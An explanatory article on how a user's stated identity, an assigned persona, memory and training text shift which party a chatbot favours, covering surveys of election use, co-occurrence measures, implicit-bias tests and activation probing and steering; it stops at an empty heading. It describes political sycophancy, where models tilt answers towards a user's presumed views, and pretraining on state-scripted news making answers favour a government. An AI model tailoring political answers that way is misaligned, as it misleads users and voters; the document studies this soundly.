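# How a stated identity changes the groups and parties a chatbot associates with a topic

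## What it means for a stated identity to change a chatbot's answer

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers with a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text which words tend to follow which. The answer depends on the question and on any other text that accompanies it. That text often describes a person. It may give the user's religion, job or party, or describe a character that a developer wants the model to play. On political questions, such descriptions can change which party the chatbot links with an issue, which side its answer favours, and sometimes which candidate it recommends.

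In an invented example, an American user asks a chatbot, "Which party should I trust on crime?" With nothing else to go on, the chatbot might describe both parties' records and leave the choice to the user. A second user says "I am a retired evangelical farmer" before asking the same question, and the answer might dwell on policing and sentencing and present the Republican position more warmly. In a third case, a developer has written "You are a progressive Democrat" in the chatbot's instructions, and it might answer in character that Democrats have earned the trust. A fourth user types only the question, but the account has stored notes from earlier chats that mention a union job and a donation to an abortion-rights group, so the answer might lean Democratic. Crime rates and the two parties' records are the same in all four cases. A real chatbot might well hedge every time.

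### How a description of a person gets into the answer

A language model writes an answer piece by piece. From all the text it has received, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment (a "token") that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The usual notation for the result is

p(answer | question, context)

which stands for the probability of an answer given the question and the context, where the context is everything else the model receives. For an answer made of the tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, this probability is a product:

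p(answer | question, context) = p(w₁ | question, context) × p(w₂ | question, context, w₁) × … × p(wₙ | question, context, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The context appears in every factor, and the formula doesn't separate its relevant parts from its irrelevant ones. A model can learn to give the word "farmer" almost no influence on its answer to a question about crime, so that the probabilities with and without the word are nearly equal, but that depends on its training. Small effects can also grow as the model generates the answer. If the farmer's introduction makes "Republicans" slightly more likely to be the first party named in the answer, it also affects what follows, because every later token depends on which party came first.

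Part of the context is text that the user never typed. Companies usually place a block of instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message. It can set the tone, rule out topics or assign the model a persona, and users seldom see it. Memory can also add to the context. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post by a research group at Princeton, describes how ChatGPT uses earlier conversations to tailor later answers, even when the user never asked it to remember anything. Even with memory switched off, the model often has access to the user's full name, approximate location and some usage data.

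Many researchers send questions through an API, an interface that lets a program query the model directly, because it gives them control over nearly all of the context. The Algorithms+Elections Project objects that the products people use add their own instructions, tools and personalisation, so an answer from the API may differ from the one a voter sees. An API experiment can isolate the effect of a single sentence very well, but it is harder to use one to learn how large that effect is for an ordinary user, whose account already holds a lot of other text.

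A chatbot's answer depends as much on the habits its model learned in training as on its context. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict text of every kind, including partisan text. In post-training, they train it further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, until it behaves as an assistant. This second stage can teach a chatbot to lay out both sides of a political dispute without choosing one. It can also teach it to agree with the user, since people who rate answers may prefer the ones they agree with. When the farmer asks about crime, the first habit would lead to a balanced answer and the second to one the farmer is likely to agree with. Post-training also teaches the model to treat the system prompt as instructions and the user's message as a request, which is one reason "You are a progressive Democrat" and "I am a progressive Democrat" may have different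 effects.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the same question can bring a different answer each time. A shift is therefore a difference between averages over many answers, on a scale that the researcher has to state. Suppose someone asks the plain question 100 times, and 80 answers name no party, 12 favour the Democrats and 8 the Republicans. Scored as the Republican share minus the Democratic share, the plain answers stand at −4 points. After the farmer's introduction, say, 74 answers name no party, 6 favour the Democrats and 20 the Republicans, which makes +14. The identity shift is the difference between the two scores:

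14 − (−4) = 18 points towards the Republicans

These numbers are invented too. With a hundred answers per version, chance could easily produce a baseline of −4 but probably not a shift of 18 points.

The same subtraction works for any text that a researcher adds to the question, and the choice of text decides what the result means.

| Quantity | What accompanies the plain question | What the researcher compares |
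|---|---|---|
| Baseline lean | Nothing | The average plain answer with a stated neutral point |
| Shift from an assigned persona | "You are a progressive Democrat", in the system prompt | Answers in that role with the plain answers |
| Shift from a user identity | "I am a retired evangelical farmer", or similar facts from memory | Answers to that user with the plain answers |
| Shift from a stated opinion | "I think Republicans are better on crime" | Answers after that opinion with the plain answers |

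A baseline lean and an identity shift can each occur without the other. One model might favour the Democrats on crime to the same degree for every user, with no identity shift. Another might be balanced when it has no information about the user but shift widely once it does. Correcting a baseline lean therefore doesn't tell a developer whether a model's answers change with the user's identity. In the numbers above, the farmer's answers lean Republican by 14 points, but the introduction moved them by 18, so a study that reported only one of these figures would be incomplete.

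When a chatbot's answers change because it was told to play a persona, the change is weak evidence about what users with that identity receive. If a developer tells a model to play a progressive Democrat and it then argues like one, it has followed an instruction. The experiment does show what the model has learned about how Democrats talk, and which issues and positions it associates with them. But a Democrat who asks for information hasn't told the model to play anyone, so the size of the persona shift doesn't indicate how much that user's identity would change the answer.

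The difference between a user identity and a stated opinion is less obvious. When a user writes "I think Republicans are better on crime", a chatbot can agree without using anything it has learned about farmers or evangelicals. The retired evangelical farmer has given no view about crime or parties. To move its answer towards the Republicans, the model has to rely on what it has learned about people of that description, many of whom vote Republican in the United States. This is an associative shortcut, in which the group's typical link to a party replaces information about the particular person. Both cases can count as political sycophancy, the tendency of a model to move its political answer towards the view that the user states or presumably holds, but only the farmer's case requires an association between a group and a party.

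Party labels fall somewhere between statements of identity and statements of opinion. "I am a progressive Democrat" states an identity, but it also comes close to stating an opinion about which party to trust. "I am 68" or "I am a farmer" reveals far less about that opinion. If an experiment mixes such labels and reports one average shift, that average may mostly reflect the effect of the partisan ones. The memory case in the opening example also involves user identity, although the user did not state one. The chatbot had only a union job and a donation as hints, and these are not equally informative.

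### Three kinds of answer

A chatbot can interpret the question "Which party should I trust on crime?" in several ways. It can make a claim about which party people associate with the topic, for instance that more voters trust the Republicans on crime. It can take a stance on the topic itself, for instance that longer prison sentences are the right response to violence. Or it can recommend a party or a candidate.

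A stated identity matters differently in each case. Polls can show which party voters trust on crime, and the result doesn't depend on who asks. If the chatbot names one party to the farmer and the other to a union member, at least one of them has received a false claim. Perhaps more often, both would receive true statements selected in a one-sided way, which is harder to detect. No poll can settle which stance to take on sentencing, but the arguments for and against long sentences don't depend on the asker's religion either. A farmer might reasonably hear more about the theft of machinery from barns, but that needn't change the answer's partisan lean. Recommendations are the difficult case, because a good adviser has to know what the person wants. Two voters with different priorities can rightly receive different suggestions, and the dispute over fair tailoring is largely about whether a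 group label can substitute for knowing those priorities.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, consulted Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about her ballot. She asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. She also asked how she could help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, in the mayoral race. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a City Council member. This is a recommendation, but it is hard to call it an identity shift. Taylor had supplied a political direction and a tactical goal, and advice on how to beat a particular candidate may follow from the goal alone. To find out what her identity contributed, someone would have to repeat the request many times with the goal intact and every sign of her politics removed.

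Most influence is probably less visible than an outright endorsement. A chatbot can decline to recommend anyone and still change what it emphasises, as the Algorithms+Elections Project found when it compared ChatGPT's answers with memory on and off. A study that counts only endorsements would miss this.

### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*. They found that 49% of adults use chatbots and 24% do so daily. They also found that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 13% use them to get news.

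For elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project gives a range of 8% to 40% of US adults, depending on how the question is asked. The lower figure comes from a Pew survey of 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, shortly before the midterm elections, which Van Green (2026) reported in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*. The project links this figure to Pew's June report, which is based on the earlier survey. It credits the upper figure to the National Conference on Citizenship, a US civic organisation, and the Carter Center.

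Differences in question wording can plausibly explain much of the gap. Pew's figure covers people who said in mid-October that they were using chatbots for information about one set of elections. For *Views on AI in elections* (2026), Verasight asked 1,000 adults in April about a broader subject, using chatbots to inform themselves about politics. About 56% said they never do, which leaves up to 44% who do so at least occasionally, close to the upper end of the range. Asking about intentions gives another figure. In *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, caucusai put the share of voters who would seek information from chatbots that autumn at 15%. Pew's 8% is the safer number for active use in the weeks before a vote, and 40% is better read as an upper bound on more loosely defined use.

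Even fewer people want help with the choice itself. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), from the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, reports that 76% of those users looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked things they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. This 40% is a share of the 8%, unrelated to the 40% at the top of the range. It rests on 427 respondents, with a margin of error of 5.7 points, and equals about 3% of all adults, which would be some eight million people out of roughly 270 million. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) described these voters. In the Verasight survey, 63% of adults were not comfortable using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate.

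A count of chatbot users misses people who read AI text in a search engine. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults in July and August, asked where people first go to check news about the midterms. Only 4% named a chatbot, but 37% named an internet search, and search engines now often place an AI summary above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults come across such summaries at least sometimes. Although many people see AI text, only 7% of respondents in the AP-NORC poll placed a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots for information about the government, the lowest share for any of the fifteen sources listed.

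Some groups of voters are more likely than others to ask chatbots about elections. In Pew's October survey, 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, against 4% of those aged 50 and over. Similarly, caucusai predicted that the voters consulting chatbots would be disproportionately young and Black, Hispanic or Asian. If a chatbot's answers shift with a user's age or ethnicity, the groups that rely on it most will receive a larger share of the shifted answers than their share of the vote.

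## How training text ties groups and parties to topics

A model learns to link evangelical farmers with the Republican Party, and other groups with other parties, during pretraining. Some words appear together in the training text far more often than chance would explain, and a model has to learn these patterns to predict text well. Simple counting is enough to show how these links come to depend on who is speaking.

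### Counting words that appear together

A common measure of how strongly two words go together is pointwise mutual information (PMI). For a party a and a topic t it is

PMI(a, t) = log₂ [p(a, t) / (p(a) p(t))]

Here p(a) is the share of sentences that name the party, p(t) is the share that mention the topic, and p(a, t) is the share that do both. If mentions of the party and the topic were independent, p(a, t) would equal p(a) times p(t), and the PMI would be 0. Each one-point increase in PMI means the two appear together twice as often, relative to chance.

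In an invented collection of 1,000,000 sentences, Party A appears in 10,000 and the topic in 5,000, so we would expect both in 10,000 × 5,000 / 1,000,000 = 50 sentences by chance. Both appear in 400, eight times the expected number. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the base-2 logarithm of this ratio, so Party A's PMI with the topic is 3. Party B also appears in 10,000 sentences but shares only 100 with the topic, twice the expected number, so its PMI is 1. The text ties both parties to the topic, but Party A more strongly.

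PMI exaggerates how strongly rare words are associated. Two names that each appear once in the million sentences, both in the same sentence, would score almost 20. *The Pile* (2021), which introduced a large open text collection for training language models, uses a measure that partly corrects for this. The measure takes the difference between the rates at which a word shares a sentence with "he" and with "she", then weights it by the square root of the word's frequency. The paper also reports similar tests for religion and race.

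### What changes when the author has a side

In the invented collection, 500 sentences mention the topic and name one of the two parties. Suppose that the politics of their authors is known:

| Author | Names Party A | Names Party B | Chance of naming Party A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 340 | 20 | 94% |
| Right-wing | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| All authors | 400 | 100 | 80% |

A program that continues a sentence on this topic should name Party A 80% of the time if it has no information about the author. This should rise to 94% if the earlier words suggest a left-wing author and fall to 43% if they suggest a right-wing one, making Party B the more likely choice. The author's politics is part of the context in p(answer | question, context), and a model that uses it will predict text better than one that ignores it. Ordinary training therefore rewards a model for changing which party it names based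 on the author's identity.

The left-wing voice moves the figure by 14 points and the right-wing voice by 37, because left-wing authors wrote 360 of the 500 sentences and the baseline already mostly reflects their writing. When one side writes most of the text on a topic, a program that applies the same rule to everyone can still produce a larger identity shift for people on the other side.

When a user writes "I am a conservative", however, the chatbot writes the answer. People who describe themselves on a web page often go on to give their own opinion, so pretraining text links a self-description directly with what the same person says next. The link with other people's replies is looser, since a reply may come from a friend or an opponent. Counts of this kind therefore explain the effect of an assigned persona more directly than the effect of a user identity, which depends more on post-training.

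### Where real models depart from the counts

A language model stores what it has learned in billions of adjustable numbers, not in a table of word pairs, and the associations appear as patterns in its internal activations. It can therefore generalise to pairs that were absent from its training text. If "soybean grower" never appears beside a party's name in training, the model can still treat it much like "farmer", because the two occur in similar sentences. The model also uses text from far beyond a single sentence and takes account of the sentence's meaning. "Party A has failed on crime" and "Party A will cut crime" each add one to a count of how often "Party A" and "crime" appear together, but they lead to very different continuations.

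A model's word associations can differ from those in a text corpus. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared a medical-text model's word probabilities for different ethnic groups with word frequencies in the corpus. In 7 of 12 comparisons, the two pointed in opposite directions. For example, "refused" was more frequent in the corpus for Black patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for them. Some of the model's differences were tiny, so a few of the seven may be noise, but a model that simply reproduced the counts would be unlikely to reverse the direction so often.

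The text also doesn't reliably reflect the real world. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) counted how often terms for race and gender appear within 100 words of a disease's name in the kind of online text that developers use for training. Terms for Black people were heavily over-represented relative to their share of the population. Terms for Hispanic people were under-represented for nearly all the diseases. The gap was most striking for tuberculosis, for which both the real prevalence among Hispanic people and GPT-4's estimate of it were higher than the text would suggest. GPT-4 must have drawn on something besides the nearby words, perhaps published statistics. A chatbot could likewise draw on polls when a user asks which party voters trust on crime.

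### Issue ownership, the human counterpart

Voters have associations of this kind too. Political scientists call it issue ownership when the public ties an issue to one party. John Petrocik, who applied the idea to US presidential elections in 1996, defined it largely as a party's reputation for handling an issue better than its rivals. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch, in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*, separated this reputation for competence from association, which is whether a voter thinks of the party when thinking of the issue. A voter can think of the Greens whenever the climate comes up and still consider their policies bad. Surveys had measured only competence, even though the usual definition included association.

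Word counts come closer to measuring association. Decades of climate speeches by a green party would raise the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the party and the climate, and so would decades of attacks on those speeches. The question "Which party should I trust on crime?" is about competence. So are the survey items that *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) put to language models, which ask whether Democrats or Republicans "would do a better job handling" issues that include illegal immigration, jobs, climate change, gun policy and crime. A model that names a party in reply may be drawing on reports of polls, a lean in its training or the association alone, and the name isn't enough to tell which.

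### What the training text contains

Most companies keep their training data secret, so the best evidence on its political content comes from open models. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because the models' training collections don't overlap. They randomly sampled 500,000 documents from the largest collection and 200,000 each from most of the others, leaving out code and mathematics, and then discarded non-English text. Two language models working together labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

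| Text collection | Model and stage of training | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 |
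| SFT mix | OLMo 3, example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, pairs of better and worse answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones everywhere, although more than nine in ten documents are neutral. The classifier that assigned these labels is imperfect. On news articles that people had already rated, it found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left to right may be higher. They could also be lower, because neutral documents are so numerous that even a low rate of false alarms would wrongly label many of them, and these errors may not fall evenly on both sides.

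Ceron and colleagues also looked at which news outlets the political documents came from, a check that did not require a slant classifier. Among documents from outlets with a known lean, between 80% and 86% came from left-leaning ones, depending on the collection. But the list held 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones, so left-leaning outlets would have supplied 79% of these documents even if every outlet had contributed equally. Much of the imbalance may therefore reflect how many left-leaning outlets were on the list.

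For identity shifts, the topics each side covers matter more than the total number of documents on each side. Left- and right-leaning documents both discuss the federal government, climate protection and relations with China. Left-leaning documents give more space to the rights of racial and LGBTQ minorities, affordable housing, renewable energy and gender equality, while right-leaning ones give more to taxation, markets, Christianity, gun laws, policing and abortion law. A cue that points to a conservative author could therefore change what an answer is about as well as which side it favours. In RefinedWeb and the DPO mix, however, the twenty most frequent topics were the same for both sides.

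### How closely models follow their data

To compare the text with the models' answers, Ceron and colleagues used eight policy issues, among them migration, social welfare, and law and order. The models responded to 239 statements from voting advice applications, tools that match users with parties, in seven European countries. Each statement came in six wordings with twelve different instructions, and the models answered every combination 30 times, which makes 2,160 answers per statement. The researchers averaged these into a stance between −1 and 1 on each issue. For the training text they calculated

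stance = (supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

In the Pile, for instance, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives (1,061 − 313) / 1,374, or 0.54. A second classifier assigned these stances with an average precision of about 78%, so roughly one in five was wrong.

Across eight issues, the stances in the training data and those of the models had an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would mean they rise and fall together perfectly. Each correlation is imprecise because it rests on only eight issues. The plausible range is 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon 2, and it includes zero for Pythia, which gave many invalid answers. Five of the seven pairings in the average involve versions of OLMo 3, so they aren't independent of one another. The pretraining collections also correlate with one another at 0.96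 on average, so a model's stances would probably match another model's training text almost as well as its own. This makes it hard to attribute the stances to any particular collection.

Ceron and colleagues describe the result as an association and don't claim that changing the data would change the answers in proportion. The result also concerns the models' baseline lean, since they had no information about who was asking. The signal was among the weakest on law and order, the issue closest to the farmer's question, in both the data and most of the models. A developer can therefore infer little from a general left lean in the data about how a model will answer a question about crime.

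Post-training data is a small part of what a model learns from, and about 2.5% of it was political, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining text. But the example conversations took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining text on five of the eight issues, and the pairs of better and worse answers did so on three. Both sets often include replies about stereotypes, inclusion and respect. A classifier might well label a refusal to insult a group as left-leaning, which could account for some of the skew. OLMo 3 already leaned the same way before post-training, so the later data seems to have strengthened that lean.

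### Testing a model for associations

Most tests of learned associations come from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words with two keys, and they tend to be faster when words they associate share a key. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) adapted the test for word embeddings in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. Word embeddings are an older technique that turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words with similar neighbours in text get similar lists. For each word, the adapted test subtracts its average similarity to unpleasant words from its average similarity to pleasant words. Embeddings from ordinary web text reproduced a range of human results, including a preference for flowers over insects and biases about race and gender. Some associations matched real statistics, such as the share of women in different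 occupations.

Chatbots call for a different test, because companies often keep the internal numbers secret and post-training changes how a model answers. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, gave eight models a list of words and two labels, and asked them to choose a label for each word. The preprint, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024), gives the score. For the labels "girl" and "boy" with school subjects, it amounts to

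score = (share of girl's words from the humanities) + (share of boy's words from science) − 1

A score of 1 is a perfect stereotype, 0 is no association and −1 is a perfect reversal. In one sample answer, GPT-4 paired "girl" with five humanities subjects and two sciences, and "boy" with five sciences and two humanities subjects, which gives a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, on race, it paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with "black", which gives a score of 1.

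The same model had passed the usual bias tests. On ambiguous questions that invite a stereotype, GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked information 98% of the time. Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found significant associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. The associations were strongest for race and weakest for religion, and larger models tended to show stronger ones. Post-training had apparently taught the models not to state stereotypes but left the underlying associations in place.

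However, the test makes the model assign every word to one of two groups, so it will reveal even a slight preference that might never affect an ordinary answer. When the researchers asked for decisions instead, such as who should lead which workshop, the bias was weaker but still significant. None of the 21 stereotypes pairs a party with an issue, so the evidence for associations between parties and issues is indirect. Later models may also behave differently if they reason before they answer, though *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning reduces this bias only selectively.

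### Muslims and violence, from GPT-3 to ChatGPT

The best-known example of a group association comes from GPT-3, which had no such training. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had it continue "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times, and 66 of the continuations contained violent language. When "Christians" replaced "Muslims", about 15% did. In an analogy task, GPT-3 matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23% of cases. The weapons and settings varied across the continuations, so the model wasn't reproducing a few memorised headlines.

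The count of 66 was probably somewhat too high because it relied on keywords that included "shot" and "ax", even inside longer words. A story about two shots of vodka would count as violent. But Abid and colleagues used the same keywords for every religion, so false positives can hardly explain a gap of 50 points. They also tried putting a compliment first. "Muslims are hard-working" made about 80% of the continuations non-violent, while "calm" had no significant effect. The adjectives that worked gave the story a different subject, which after "luxurious" was often money.

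In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) found only a very weak bias against Muslims in a later version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had post-trained to avoid toxic output. When they replaced the word "Muslim" with common Muslim names, violent continuations increased again. The names of Muslim celebrities from non-violent fields produced relatively few. This is what one would expect if the model relies on an association between Muslims and violence when it has no other information about the person.

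Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, extended the test to ChatGPT and checked the apparently violent continuations by hand. When the prompt contained the word "Muslim", ChatGPT's bias was many times stronger than its predecessor's, although still weaker than GPT-3's. When the prompt contained only names, ChatGPT and its predecessor had similar rates. An improvement from post-training can evidently fade in the next model. All of these models are now several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current ones. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) reviews more recent work that has also found a subtler asymmetry, in which answers to factual questions about religion and morals over-represent dominant groups, including secular Westerners.

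### Experiments that change the training text

Only an experiment that changes the training text can show whether the text causes the answers. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports one with two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The researchers continued pretraining each model on six partisan collections of news and social media posts. The models' political answers generally moved left or right to match the leaning of the new text. Most of the shifts were small, which suggests that a modest amount of new text can't easily undo what a model has already learned.

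*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. The researchers took Llama 2 13b, an open model with little Chinese in its original training, and gave separate copies additional pretraining on news articles that the government had scripted, unscripted state-controlled news matched by topic and date, or a random sample of other Chinese web pages. All copies then received the same kind of post-training in English. When asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave a more favourable answer than the base model almost 80% of the time.

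The other two collections also made answers more favourable, but less so. This comparison makes the experiment persuasive because it separates the effect of the government's wording from that of Chinese text or Chinese news in general. In one example, the researchers asked whether China is an autocracy. The base model and the copy trained on ordinary web pages both answered yes. The copy trained on unscripted state news answered that the system is a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted news answered no and used the term "people's democracy".

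The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. The new articles were also the last text used in the model's pretraining, and they were in a language that was rare in its earlier training data. The same 6,400 articles would probably have far less effect among the billions of pages used to train a commercial model. Waight and colleagues call the design an imperfect approximation of retraining a large model from scratch. But state text isn't rare in real training data. They matched 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a large open collection, to state-coordinated news, and the share reached almost 24% among documents with certain political keywords.

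Like the author's voice in the invented table, the language of the question in this experiment changes which part of the training text most affects the answer. Commercial models show a similar pattern. Waight and colleagues report on a companion site that nine people compared answers without knowing their origin, and judged the one given in Chinese more favourable to China than the English one in 75.3% of cases. The separation between languages isn't complete. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that the Chinese articles also affected answers in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

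Across 37 countries with a language largely their own, models also gave answers more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, but a state can supply a large share of the text available in a language with few other sources online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports a share as high as 17.8% of web training data for Uyghur.

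## What an identity in the prompt changes inside the model

Adding "You are a progressive Democrat" to a prompt changes the model's activations, the numbers it computes afresh for every prompt. The weights, which are learned in training and store the model's associations, stay the same. In open models, whose weights anyone can download, researchers can record the activations with and without the persona and compare them.

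### Reading and changing activations

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in much of this research, has 32. At every token, each of its layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers, called activations, which are the next layer's input. A step called attention lets the list at one token draw on the lists at earlier tokens, so "Democrat" in the system prompt can affect the numbers at the end of a question about crime. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last layer's list at the last token.

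Two dimensions are enough to show the methods. In an invented model with only two activations per token, "good" stands at (0, 3) and "bad" at (0, −1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 4), an arrow that points from "bad" to "good". Such an arrow is a direction, and researchers call it a semantic axis when it runs between two opposites. Subtracting "conservative" from "liberal" gives another axis, which in this model depends on the system prompt:

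| System prompt | "liberal" | "conservative" | Liberal–conservative axis | Cosine with the good–bad axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Liberal persona | (2, 3) | (−2, 0) | (4, 3) | 0.6 |
| Conservative persona | (2, 0) | (−2, 3) | (4, −3) | −0.6 |

The last column uses cosine similarity, which measures how far two arrows point the same way, whatever their lengths:

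cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b)

The cosine between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Under the liberal persona, the liberal–conservative axis is (4, 3), with length 5, and the good–bad axis is (0, 4), with length 4, so their cosine is (4 × 0 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 4) = 0.6. The liberal–conservative axis has turned so that its liberal end points partly towards "good". The same formula measures how closely a single word aligns with an axis. Here, "liberal" at (2, 3) has a cosine of 0.83 with the good–bad axis, and "conservative" at (−2, 0) has a cosine of 0.

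A linear probe predicts a label from activations. To build one for party, a researcher records the activations for many texts by known Democrats and Republicans, and a fitting program finds the weights that best separate the two groups:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

If the program sets the weights to 1 and 0 and b to 0, the probe labels a text at (2, 2) as Democratic and one at (−2, 2) as Republican. The weights (1, 0) also form a direction. Steering adds or subtracts a multiple of a direction while the model is writing. Subtracting 4 × (1, 0) from (2, 2) gives (−2, 2), so the later layers work with numbers typical of a Republican text. Ablation removes the numbers' component along the direction, which here would leave (0, 2).

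In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) point out that a successful probe shows that someone can decode an attribute from the activations, but the attribute may have no influence on the answer. Steering is a better test of influence because researchers change the activations and observe how the answer changes. But a strong push can produce activations that no real prompt would cause, so the size of a steering effect is weak evidence of how much a stated identity changes answers in ordinary use.

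### From one word in the system prompt to the answer

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) investigated how a stated identity affects a model's answers. They gave Llama 3.2 1B about 14,000 multiple-choice exam questions with a system prompt that told it to answer as an Asian student, a white student, a good student or another kind of student, changing only the word that described the student. They then selected questions that the model answered correctly with one identity and incorrectly with another. They reran the prompt that had led to the wrong answer, copying in activations from the correct run component by component to see which copies restored the correct answer.

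The components that mattered most were attention in layers 9 to 11 and the steps in layers 1 to 3 that process each token separately. In the first layer, copying the activations at the identity word alone had almost as much effect as copying them at every token. The early layers apparently fill out the meaning of the identity word, and attention in the middle layers then carries that meaning to the position where the model chooses an answer.

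The effect on the answers was small. Students described unflatteringly were on average 0.27 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than students described flatteringly, and the racial identities showed no consistent pattern. But exam questions have fixed answers, so an identity has less room to change the response than it does with a question like "Which party should I trust on crime?"

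### How a partisan persona rearranges words

Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026), in *Persona Perspectives*, looked for the kind of turn shown in the invented table. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the system prompt "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican". For comparison, they ran the model with no system prompt and with an instruction to respond as a helpful AI assistant.

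Under each of the four conditions, they placed thousands of common English words in five short requests, such as one asking what the word means to the model. For each word, they averaged the activations at the last token of the five requests. Most of the results come from layer 24, three quarters of the way through the model. They also built 33 axes, among them good–bad, soft–hard and collective–individual, each from the average difference between the two words in ten pairs of opposites. After they removed function words and the words that define the axes, 9,493 words remained. They recomputed the word averages and the axes for every system prompt.

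Without a system prompt, a word's position on the liberal–conservative axis was unrelated to its position on the good–bad axis (correlation 0.02). The helpful-assistant prompt raised the correlation only to 0.21. When a single sentence in the system prompt gave the model a liberal persona, words nearer to "liberal" were also nearer to "good" (correlation 0.75), and with a one-sentence conservative persona, words nearer to "conservative" were nearer to "good" (correlation 0.79).

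The directions of the axes changed in the same way. With the liberal persona, the liberal end of the political axis had a cosine of 0.39 with "good", 0.40 with "successful" and 0.52 with "us" as opposed to "them". With the conservative persona, the conservative end had cosines of 0.47, 0.45 and 0.48 with the same three. Without a system prompt, all of these cosines were close to zero. This isn't independent evidence, since words tend to have similar positions on two axes that point in similar directions.

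The persona also caused smaller changes in the associations between words that don't name a party. Under the liberal persona, "collective" was associated with "strong", "successful" and "good", with cosine similarities of about 0.3 to 0.4, while under the conservative persona it was nearly unrelated to them. Under the conservative persona, "hard" was associated with "good" (0.29, compared with almost zero under the liberal persona) and more closely with "strong" than under the liberal persona. "Masculine" was also weakly associated with "strong" and "good". Political psychologists have described similar differences between American liberals and conservatives, so the persona evidently did more than make the model associate its own side's name with positive words.

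None of these axes is a policy issue, however. The 9,493 words surely include "police" and "tax", but the correlations are calculated over all the words together, so they don't measure how far any one topic moved towards a party. The result shows that a persona changes which side the model associates with good things. That change could easily lead the model to name a different party on crime, but the experiment didn't test this.

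The measure also differs from a model's default political lean, since a model can evidently favour one side in its answers without generally associating that side's name with "good". When Kozlowski and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B about disputed political claims without a system prompt, it tended to endorse liberal positions and challenge conservative ones, although "liberal" and "good" were unrelated in its activations.

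### Whether the pattern is more than one model's quirk

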